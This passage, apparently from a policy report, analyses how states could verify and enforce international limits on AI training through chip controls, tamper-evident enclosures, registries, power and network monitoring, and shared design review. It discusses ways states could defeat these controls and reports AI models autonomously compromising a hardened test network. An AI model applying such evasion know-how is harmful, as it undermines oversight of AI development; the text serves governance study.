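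Once a flaw is made public, defenders have to fix it before attackers exploit it. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. By December 2026 the agency was advising organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

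That advice assumes that owners want their systems repaired, but here the owner may prefer the flaw because it removes the limits on its chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first flexHEG firmware might expire after about a month. If a working exploit appeared three days after disclosure, a state that installed the fix on the last permitted day could still have about 27 days of unrestricted computing. Blocking a return to older firmware prevents a state from reinstalling the flawed version, but not from delaying the fix. A state that waits until its rival has updated can, for a while, be the only one able to break the rules.

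The parties could shorten the deadline in an emergency and require each chip to attest that it has the new version. This would close the gap for declared chips that respond. Some flexHEG proposals would protect owners against abusive new rules by letting them decline updates, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that nobody could then force an owner to repair the original firmware.

A flaw in the chip's permanent circuits may have no software fix. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add new security hardware to the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their value for frontier development. If a repair followed the same schedule, the flawed chips would remain useful for frontier development for 3.7 to 7.9 years. Security parts attached to existing chips would be quicker to replace, but they may be easier for an attacker to detach.

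Whether a repair restores trust depends on how the flaw was discovered. If a joint review finds it before anyone has exploited it, and both sides quickly attest to installing the fix, trust may even increase. If the flaw is discovered because one side used it, the fix closes that route but does not show what the violator did in the meantime. It may have trained a model, copied another, or extracted private keys that let it keep forging records until the other side stops accepting them. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the parties can recover from a shock as long as the breach has not given the violator too large an advantage. This is another reason to detect a breach quickly, even when the parties hope to save the agreement.

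The parties could turn the chips off while they investigate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this whenever its technical body could not get enough assurance that chips were not doing forbidden work. The treaty would also require continual checks, by inspectors or other approved methods, that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat shutdown as the fallback that makes control of declared chips technically reliable. If every chip is in a monitored facility, the operator can cut the power to all of them from one point and, as a last resort, close the facility. An inspector can confirm that a building has no power without knowing how secure the chips inside are.

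Koopmanschap and Barten leave out commercial costs and objections about sovereignty, which are likely to decide whether a government uses this fallback. Turning off a major country's AI data centers because of an unconfirmed flaw would disrupt its economy, and a rival could raise false suspicions to cause that disruption. The shutdown would also have to affect both sides similarly. If the flaw were in American chips and China's data centers used a different design, only the United States would lose its computing power. A government would more readily accept a shutdown that covered only the largest training clusters and ended on a fixed date unless inspectors found evidence of a breach.

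### How well protected hardware resists attack

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if tampering costs more than some attackers can afford. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector quickly and cheaply see that an attack has happened, though it may not stop one.

Most existing chip security protects owners from outsiders, but a control on AI chips has to work when the owner is the attacker and can keep the device in a laboratory for months. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the cloud security features in current AI chips do not protect a GPU's operation against physical attack. Suppliers of these features generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as outside their scope.

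O'Gara and colleagues add that the components a control would rely on, such as secure memory and meters, would become far more attractive targets. They want researchers to retest these parts with that in mind. Aarne and Petrie also distrust commercial products because manufacturers rush to release new chips and buyers can rarely judge how secure they are. They expect a slower, open design process with expert review to do considerably better.

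Ansari's comparison of attackers shows that the threat to the controls depends heavily on who is attacking. A company that wants to avoid licence fees or reporting would mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing techniques can in principle address. A well-funded private group could carry out selected physical attacks with commercially available equipment. A major state could take a chip apart and study it completely. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper and more widely available, so others may gain abilities that only states have today.

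The most relevant security record comes from cryptographic processors, small protected devices that store keys for banks and governments. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, certified at level 4, the highest level of the US government standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had extracted secret keys from an older IBM device in 2001. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that nobody outside government can reliably estimate the cost per device.

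If defeating the enclosure costs $10,000 a device, a state could free 100,000 chips for $1 billion, which a great power could easily afford if it expected a decisive advantage. At $1 million a device, freeing the same number would cost $100 billion, but extracting a model from one device would still cost only $1 million. An enclosure can therefore be good enough to prevent forbidden training and still fail to protect a valuable model.

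The certified devices also have advantages that an AI chip would lack. Their makers protect them partly by publishing little about their defences, and an open design like the flexHEG's would give up much of that secrecy. The enclosure would also have to release up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip, so air, liquid or heat would have to cross the boundary meant to keep attackers out. Putting many chips in one large enclosure makes the engineering easier, but then a single breach exposes all of them, and staff may need to open the enclosure whenever a chip fails.

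This evidence suggests that a major state could probably defeat a few protected devices but would struggle to tamper with a large declared cluster without leaving signs. The chance of a shared flaw is much harder to estimate, because a state that had found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Tamper-evidence instead of tamper-proofing

Because perfect protection is unlikely, Ansari argues for a standard closer to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites. The agency can accept breakable seals as long as a broken one is noticeable, because a government considering a violation then expects to get caught. Chip controls could work the same way if tampering left evidence that inspectors could later find in the devices or in the chip registry.

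Petrie and Aarne explain that tamper-evidence is enough for verification, because an altered device only needs to be discredited before it can mislead anyone on a large scale. It is not enough for enforcement against a state that no longer cares about being caught. The flexHEG's optional self-destruct circuits would have to disable the AI chip before the attacker got around the rules, and the sensors that trigger them would need a battery to work when the power is off.

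Tamper-evident enclosures would probably be simpler and quicker to build, and inspectors could adapt the seals and round-the-clock cameras already used for nuclear materials. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's chips without detection. Devices could also send frequent all-clear signals, and if one stopped, inspectors would know which device to examine.

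Both approaches can produce false alarms. If each device had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of wrongly detecting an attack, a cluster of 100,000 devices would have about ten false alarms a year. An inspector can visit a tamper-evident device and find nothing wrong, but if the devices destroy themselves, the owner loses ten expensive chips and the rival sees ten apparent attempts to break the rules.

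Tamper-evidence deters only a government that wants to hide what it is doing. O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish attackers who spend little and are anxious to avoid discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and don't mind discovery. Tamper-evidence works against the first two. It does not deter a government that has decided to leave the agreement, which can break every seal overnight and accept that the broken seals will show what it has done.

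### How AI changes attack and defence

Searching for a flaw in firmware is skilled research, and AI systems are rapidly getting better at it. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

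The models' methods are more relevant to chips than their success. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, using knowledge of protocols, operating systems and cryptography. Looking for weaknesses in the firmware of a guarantee processor would require much the same skills.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of the network's defences, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. The target was an office network, which has far more code than a security chip and is much harder to check thoroughly. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

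The result is also relevant to the exception Aarne and Petrie allow for very brief breaches. Taking over one simulated network in 15 hours is very far from a decisive blow against a state. But a state could run many copies of a model at once against different targets, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A decisive breach lasting only hours or days is therefore harder to dismiss than it was in April 2025. This strengthens the case for having chips enforce at least some limits on how states use the most capable models.

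A country that leads in using AI to find flaws may not keep its lead for long. Haigh said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the frontier by four to six months, and that models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra in cyber skills would probably be openly available during 2027. AISI's 2025 evaluations found a lag of six to ten months. Many countries may therefore be able to find a flaw in about half a year that only the leading model can find today. Half a year is long enough for a one-sided failure of the controls, particularly if the leader uses the flaw before others discover it.

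Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before the chips leave the factory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used frontier models to search a test version of AISI's research platform for configuration errors. They found and fixed several real problems. States that shared an open design could each search it with their best models and insist on repairs before signing an agreement.

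Machine-checked proofs could go further than testing because they can establish that a program meets its specification in every case, not only in the cases someone tried. O'Gara and colleagues think that proving every component correct under all relevant conditions would probably be infeasible, but that doing so for the most critical ones would be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie consider the guarantee processor's logic and firmware especially suitable for such proofs and mention seL4, a small operating-system core with machine-checked proofs, as a possible building block. AI systems have become good at writing these proofs, which should make it practical to cover much more of the code.

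A formal proof shows only that a system meets its specification under certain assumptions. If engineers forget to forbid something in the specification, the proof will not reveal the omission. A proof about firmware usually assumes that the circuits beneath it behave correctly, and a physical attacker tries to make them misbehave. Aarne and Petrie note that physical defences are much less suitable for formal proof than software is.

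Timing also favours the attacker. Engineers have to finalise a chip's circuits before they manufacture it, and attackers can study it for as long as it stays in service. A chip that a state installs in 2027 and uses for four years must withstand the AI systems of 2031. Defenders can use each new model to search the firmware for flaws and repair them, but they cannot change the circuits. It therefore makes sense to keep the permanent circuits few and simple enough to prove correct, and to leave the rest in firmware that the parties can replace. AI will probably make serious firmware flaws rarer in designs built and maintained this way, but it does much less to secure the enclosure around the chip.

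## Monitoring that does not depend on the chip

A flaw that disables the controls on every chip of one design is most dangerous when the chips are the only source of evidence. The main safeguard is to use several independent checks. If inspectors also count the chips, measure their power use and interview the people who run them, a state that has broken the firmware still has to get past those checks.

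*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation without the others. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices: taps on the network links between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

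Layers of monitoring help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose three checks each miss a violation 30 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that the violator has a trick that defeats every check, that figure rises to about 12 percent. Adding a fourth check that the same trick defeats would lower it only to about 11 percent.

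The most important weakness shared by a chip's signed records, network taps and power meters is that they work only at sites inspectors know about, so none of them can detect a secret data center. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into four tasks: confirming that a state describes its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. A sensible violator will cheat where inspectors are least likely to catch it. For example, if inspectors would catch 95 percent of cheating at declared sites but only 40 percent of secret sites, better network taps will not deter a state that can build a secret site.

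### What each check can find

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Declared chips that have moved or disappeared | Chips that nobody entered, and what any chip computes |
| Factory oversight | New chips that someone diverts before installation | Chips sold before oversight began |
| Data-center inspection | Missing chips, broken seals, hidden rooms | Unsuspected sites and most firmware flaws |
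| Power meters | Large amounts of undeclared work at a known site | Work small enough to fit within the measurement error |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not match the declared work | Work inside a single server, and encrypted traffic |
| Satellites | Large undeclared sites | Small, buried or well-disguised sites |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Any violation that enough people know about | Projects run by a few loyal people |

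A registry records each chip's serial number, owner and location. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would give states 120 days to submit registries of their chip clusters. States would update the registries at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the registry until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that owners could not remove working chips from it by reporting them as broken.

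Owners can leave chips off a registry, so inspectors need an independent count from the factories. The MIRI draft would have monitors follow new chips from the fabrication of processors and memory through packaging and assembly to a declared data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to hold a missile. But an AI chip fits in a briefcase, so inspectors would have to count chips inside the plant. Koopmanschap and Barten expect production tracking to work because so few firms make the essential parts and nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. They have not tested this expectation, and tracking would require Chinese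 factories to admit the same monitors as TSMC's factories.

Inspectors inside a building can notice things that no chip reports, such as an extra cable or an empty rack. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their plans, including during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. Inspectors could also stay permanently. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

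**Power and network measurements.** Hidden work at a declared site uses computing time and electricity, so either the declared jobs run more slowly than they should or the chips draw more power than those jobs need. Estimates of how fast the jobs should run and how much power they need are imprecise, and in a cluster of 100,000 chips a 5 percent error could conceal the work of 5,000.

A network tap copies some of the data passing between servers so inspectors can compare it with a rerun of parts of the declared job. At 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it can keep only samples. Links between individual chips are about ten times faster, and Baker and colleagues say tapping them would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. The owner would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. In 2025, nobody had worked out how to prove from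 the traffic that a cluster had run only the declared program.

Engineers are now building small trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s. A second company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes the failures it finds. Amodo has an interest in this work succeeding, and one rack is much smaller than a frontier cluster, but the work is producing published attacks, which the field has lacked most.

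Taps and meters can come from different suppliers than the AI chips, so a flaw in the chips may not affect them. But if every data center used the same tap, the taps could share a flaw. A violator would then need two exploits, one for the chips and one for the taps.

**Satellites and electricity records.** Cooling equipment is the best sign of a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s, or other chips of equal capacity, need about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A building that small with an array of cooling towers looks unusual. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One program that recognises data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four sites below that level.

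Electricity records can narrow the search, but factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. The MIRI draft suggests visiting aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centers. An owner who generates power on site can stay out of the utility's records.

**People.** Projects that involve many people are hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built the data centers. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is 95 percent with 300 people and 26 percent with 30. A state can reduce the risk by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely.

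Governments can try to make reporting safer and more rewarding. Scher cites an American programme for reporting financial crime that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant in a secret state project would need protection more than money, and under the MIRI draft, states would offer asylum to informants and their families. Automation makes these measures less effective, because a project whose research is done mostly by AI systems has fewer people who might talk. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement takes effect.

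### What random sampling can catch

The results in the earlier example of random inspections follow from a general formula. If inspectors test a fraction f of all devices and always recognise tampering, the chance of finding at least one of k altered devices is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^k

Testing 1 device in 1,000 gives inspectors a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 0.1 percent chance of detecting a single altered device. Testing 3 in 1,000 raises these chances to 95 percent and 0.3 percent. If inspectors repeated the smaller test every month with a fresh sample, they would almost certainly detect the batch within a year, but would still have a 99 percent chance of missing the single device.

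The test may also miss tampering. If it detects an altered device with probability r, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fr)^k. If r is one half, the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 falls from 63 to 39 percent. Inspectors can make up for this by testing twice as many devices.

If every device has the same flaw, examining one is enough, provided the test can recognise the flaw. If it can't, r is zero, and examining a million devices would not reveal it. Comparing devices with each other doesn't help either, because they all match.

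If flawed firmware leaves a training run out of its records, a power meter may still register the electricity the run used. Colleagues may also know about the flaw if someone put it there deliberately. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's design normally needs several approvals and that many people would learn of it.

### How long hidden chips would need

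The time available to inspectors depends on how many chips a violator has hidden. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. Training time is then

time = total operations / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

A training run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 hidden chips about 290 days and 100,000 chips about 29 days. The table also shows how better algorithms or a stolen model would shorten these times.

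| Starting point | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Today's algorithms | 290 days | 29 days |
| One year of better algorithms | 96 days | 10 days |
| Two years of better algorithms | 32 days | 3 days |
| A stolen model that needs 1 percent as much further training | 3 days | 7 hours |

The rows for better algorithms use an estimate, cited in the MIRI draft, that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. An advance of that size would cut 290 days to 40.

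Inspectors might not know that a rival had made an algorithmic advance. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research programme would probably need more chips eventually. Even so, a government that counted a rival's hidden chips correctly could still badly overestimate its breakout time if it missed such an advance.

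A violator that steals a model needs even less time because it starts from finished weights. If the model can already do what the agreement was meant to prevent, the violator can skip training and use its hidden chips to run the model. Enforcing a limit on training therefore includes guarding the weights of permitted models.

If intelligence agencies take six months to find a secret site, ministers take one month to decide on a response, and the response takes two months to work, the total is about 270 days. That is just fast enough to interrupt a run on 10,000 chips with today's algorithms, but far too slow in every other case in the table. After training, the state still has to put the model to use to gain a decisive advantage, but other governments can't assume this will take long.

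The MIRI draft sets a much lower limit of 10^24 operations. On the assumptions above, 10,000 hidden chips would pass it in about three days. MIRI estimates 1.2 days because it assumes that each chip does about 2.5 times as much useful work. No inspection system could reliably catch a run that short in progress, so enforcing the limit depends on preventing hidden clusters of this size. MIRI would allow unmonitored groups of up to 16 H100s, which would take two years to reach the limit.

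### Missing chips and older chips

A state could build many such clusters from chips that nobody can currently locate. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owning company but identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of that million are probably in ordinary commercial use, but they would be enough for ten secret clusters of 100,000 chips. They conclude that nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively hiding its sites.

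Smuggling makes an honest declaration harder. The MIRI draft estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Beijing may not know where all of these chips are, and the sales records were false from the start. The United States could find a large gap between its own estimate and China's register even if China had declared every chip it knew about.

The missing chips will become a smaller share of the world's computing power as factories produce more. But the MIRI draft argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and better algorithms would let the same chips train more capable models. Hidden chips would also fail over time, however, and factory oversight would make them hard to replace. A secret cluster would therefore shrink, though perhaps not as fast as algorithms improved.

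Older chips in known places are a simpler problem. They lack the controls an agreement would call for, but inspectors can keep them in monitored buildings and attach taps and meters. Replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of four million new H100s at $120 billion. The MIRI draft suggests that engineers could add controls to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, each chip would need continuous on-site monitoring or would have to stay switched off.

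### Three proposals compared

The three main proposals are a general design for verification, a draft treaty, and a method for finding weak points in such plans.

| | Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | MIRI draft, November 2025 | Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would verify | Compliance with agreed rules on models, data and code, in projects that use thousands of chips for months | A ban on training above 10^24 operations, approval of runs above 10^22, and limits on AI research | That all AI chips above a chosen threshold are under control |
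| Reliance on functions in the chip | One layer of six | Low at first, greater once secure functions exist | One tool among several, with shutdown as the fallback |
| Access it asks of states | Monitoring devices in data centers, interviews with staff, protected whistleblowing | Registers, inspectors at every cluster above 16 H100s, monitored factories, interviews with researchers | Inspectors at every controlled site and tracking of all new chips |

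Baker and colleagues ask for the least intrusive access. Their methods leave small projects alone and are meant to give inspectors little more than a yes or no about compliance. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers develop them much further. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

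Under the far more demanding MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10^22 operations, after their technical body had access to the code and data. A state under suspicion would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the executive council. The council would start with only the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by giving states no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, though Scher notes that no state has ever requested one. If states are afraid to request inspections, the right to do so may not deter violations much more than a right subject to a rival's veto.

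Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight earlier plans, including the other two in the table, and found that the plans focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls. They do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

The proposals differ on how useful satellites are. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, because a state can put a data center underground or underwater, and would rely more on tracing chips from the factory and on people who know about the project. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites the main way to find sites of 10,000 H100s or more that nobody has tried to hide. Their results suggest that an agreement is much easier to verify if clusters below that size pose little danger.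 Even if smaller clusters pose little danger now, that may change soon. If algorithms improve threefold each year, then after two years about 1,100 chips could do what takes 10,000 today, and a site that small is very hard to distinguish from an ordinary building.

### Responding to a violation

Detection deters a government only if it expects a damaging response. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations, but a would-be violator expects the other side to act on only a third of those caught. The violator then puts the chance of a response at 30 percent. Improving detection to 99 percent would raise this to 33 percent, whereas persuading the violator that the other side would act on two thirds would raise it to 60 percent.

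Early evidence, such as an unexplained power line or a shipment that doesn't match the registry, will usually be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the suspect cluster and partial penalties. The MIRI draft would require the accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then immediately ordered an inspection, inspectors could be inside about six days after the complaint. This is quick compared with a 290-day breakout but too slow to stop one that takes seven hours.

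Investigators would also have to decide whether a company had acted alone. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments to report violations on their territory and cloud providers to report violations on their computers. A government would show good faith by promptly reporting an illegal project, and would look complicit if it stayed silent about a large one.

Once a violation is beyond doubt, the other parties could resume their own restricted work, impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or attack the project. The MIRI draft is unusually explicit about force. As a last resort, it would allow states to sabotage or bomb a project that broke the agreement, provided they published their aims and stopped once the danger had passed. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. That promise might hold if the target were a small state, but neither the United States nor China seems likely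 to accept the bombing of its own data centers.

Less drastic measures also need preparation. Sanctions may require new laws and the agreement of allies. If getting these takes six months, the sanctions will come too late for most of the cases in the breakout table. Governments could draft the laws in advance, agree on penalties for particular violations and tell each other what to expect.

Even a well-prepared response may fail against a state that is willing to endure it. The MIRI draft cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. The United States and China would be much harder to coerce. Each would probably take most seriously the threat that the other would resume its own forbidden work. That threat is credible only if the other still has chips that can do the work.

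## How rivals could trust a design and share control of it

A state could lose the use of its AI chips without anyone breaking the controls on them. A rival might have hidden a weakness in the design before both sides adopted it, or might withhold a key that the chips need to keep running. In either case, inspectors could still find every chip exactly as the agreement specified.

### Hidden weaknesses

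A backdoor is an intentional flaw that lets someone get around a system's protections. In a shared control on AI chips, a backdoor might let whoever planted it exempt their own chips from the rules or interfere with everyone else's. Petrie requires that nobody be able to use an off-switch's security blocks to stop legitimate work, leak data or alter results.

Both sides would be running the same design, so the most valuable backdoor would be one that only its author could use. A likely precedent is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST, the US standards agency, ratified in 2007. Whoever chose its constants could keep a secret key for predicting its output. Cloudflare's *How the NSA (may have) put a backdoor in RSA’s cryptography* (2014) describes an allegation that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, did this, and Cook's *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026)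 states it as fact.

Publishing a design makes a backdoor harder to hide but doesn't rule one out. Cloudflare points to a programming contest whose entrants write harmless-looking code that does something malicious. A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, can also insert a backdoor that isn't in the source. Reviewers can guard against this by compiling the code themselves and comparing the results. To check a chip, they have to take samples apart and photograph the circuits.

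### The elliptic-curve seeds

Doubts about a design can outlast the people who made it. Elliptic curves underlie the digital signatures that secure much of the web, and Petrie's main off-switch design would use such signatures to check licences. In 2000 NIST adopted curves of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, with each b derived by hashing an arbitrary number called a seed. A bad choice of b could make signatures easy to forge, and the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts.

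Because of the hashing, the NSA couldn't choose b directly. But it could have tried one seed after another until it got a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. If one curve in a billion had such a weakness, about a billion tries would probably have been enough.

Nobody could produce records showing where the seeds came from. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee said to have generated them, remembered hashing a joke about deserving a raise, but he could not reconstruct the phrase, and he died in 2023. In 2019, NIST answered a records request by saying it had no relevant documents, according to MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

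Most specialists trusted the curves anyway. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda offered a reward in 2023 for finding the original phrases, partly to calm public fears. He cited an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that if a weakness were common enough for the NSA to exploit this way, outside researchers would have found it within 25 years.

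In October 2026 an internal Claude model at Anthropic found the answer in under half an hour. It set aside the story about the joke and tested 34 set-ups of random number generators from the 1990s, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). The seeds came from an ordinary generator that set its starting value from the computer's clock. Running the generator backwards gave ten starting times, all between May 1997 and April 1998.

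Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and calculated how many options it left the NSA. Even if the agency could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable curves that followed, it would have had only about a billion options. An attack that two other cryptographers had suggested would have used about 10^21 options. The published curves include only about half of the valid ones the generator produced, and nobody knows why.

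The answer came just as engineers were preparing to replace these curves with signatures that can withstand quantum computers. Experts had been reassured mainly by 25 years of public study that found nothing. Rivals would have far less time to build trust in chip controls, because an AI chip may be obsolete after four or five years. AI may solve some such puzzles quickly, but it succeeded here because the generator had left a recognisable pattern.

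Two states could easily avoid a dispute over the arbitrary numbers in a chip's design. Each would secretly choose a random number and publish a hash of it. Both would then reveal their numbers and combine them, and the result would be unpredictable as long as either side had chosen honestly. But most of the design consists of engineering decisions, which nobody can make at random.

### Three routes to a trusted design

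Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for rivals to agree on a design.

The quickest approach is to review an existing design. The manufacturer hands over its documents and source code, and the other side's experts ask for the reason behind each design decision. Petrie and colleagues also propose that the experts take components apart to check that they match the documents. The main drawback is lost secrecy. Security features are often closely tied to the rest of a manufacturer's proprietary chip, so reviewers might have to see much of the chip to understand them, and other manufacturers would find the features hard to copy. A review may also miss a subtle flaw, and Aarne and Petrie recognise that a very suspicious state might reject anything its rival had designed alone.

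Designing the controls jointly makes it harder to plant a flaw, because engineers from both sides compare each choice with the alternatives before adopting it. Nobody has published a cost estimate for such a project between rivals. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a single outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to build a working flexHEG for leading chips, and could have a tamper-evident enclosure ready for use in one to three years. Even several times that sum would be trivial for a great power, but negotiating every decision could add years.

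Joint design fails if someone can argue convincingly for a bad choice. Valsorda makes this point about cryptographic standards, where people can argue rationally for many different options. Secrecy may also hinder joint design, because some of the people who know most about defeating enclosures probably work for intelligence agencies, and pointing out a weakness could reveal a method their agency uses elsewhere.

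Duplicate processors require the least cooperation. Each bloc makes a guarantee processor to the same specification, every device contains both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor can't authorise forbidden work because the other's output won't match. Countries outside the two blocs can trust the device too, provided they don't think the blocs are colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the security hardware might then add 10 percent to the cost of a chip instead of 5 percent. For a $30,000 chip the difference is $1,500, or $150 million for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

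Duplicate processors protect much better against false permission than against false refusal. If a mismatch locks the device, a bloc with a backdoor in its own processor could change that processor's output on command and shut down its rival's data centers. Processors without backdoors might also produce different outputs, because encryption uses random numbers and both processors would have to use the same ones. A mistake in the shared specification would affect both. The part that compares the outputs also needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, though this would make it even harder to remove heat.

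Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs make each other's guarantee processors, because the maker could build in a hidden way to restrict its rival's chips.

The best approach is probably to combine review with joint design. A review may be enough for firmware and circuit logic, which suit formal proofs, while joint design is most valuable for the enclosure. Petrie would also put several kinds of security block on each chip so that a flaw in one algorithm would not unlock all of them. One kind uses no cryptography, so nobody has to trust an elliptic curve. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the licence issuer also knows, and accepts a licence only if the licence contains the 50 bits the block requested. Everyone must therefore trust the issuer to keep the bits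 secret.

A trusted design also has to get through the factory unchanged. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the manufacturing machines to the agreed design and stationing someone from each bloc in the plant. They would also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that a state couldn't sabotage a batch and then arrange to buy it.

### Three approvers and a three-month deadline

Whoever holds a chip's keys controls it, even if the chip is flawless. The supplier or its government holds the keys when a supplier puts controls on exported chips. Under a rule-enforcing agreement, the keys are held by the approvers, the states or blocs whose signatures can change the rules. Each guarantee processor stores the approvers' public keys and installs an update if it has valid signatures from enough different approvers.

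Aarne and Petrie consider it simple and workable to require all approvers to sign new rules and to have each set of rules expire after a period such as three months. But the approvers may fail to agree on new rules in time, so they also need to decide how many of them must sign to extend the old ones.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of other countries, and the current rules expire on 1 April.

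| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | What one state can do alone | What two states can do together |
|---|---|---|
| No extension allowed | Shut everyone down | Shut everyone down |
| One | Secretly keep the old rules | Secretly keep the old rules |
| Two | Neither | Secretly keep the old rules, or shut everyone down |

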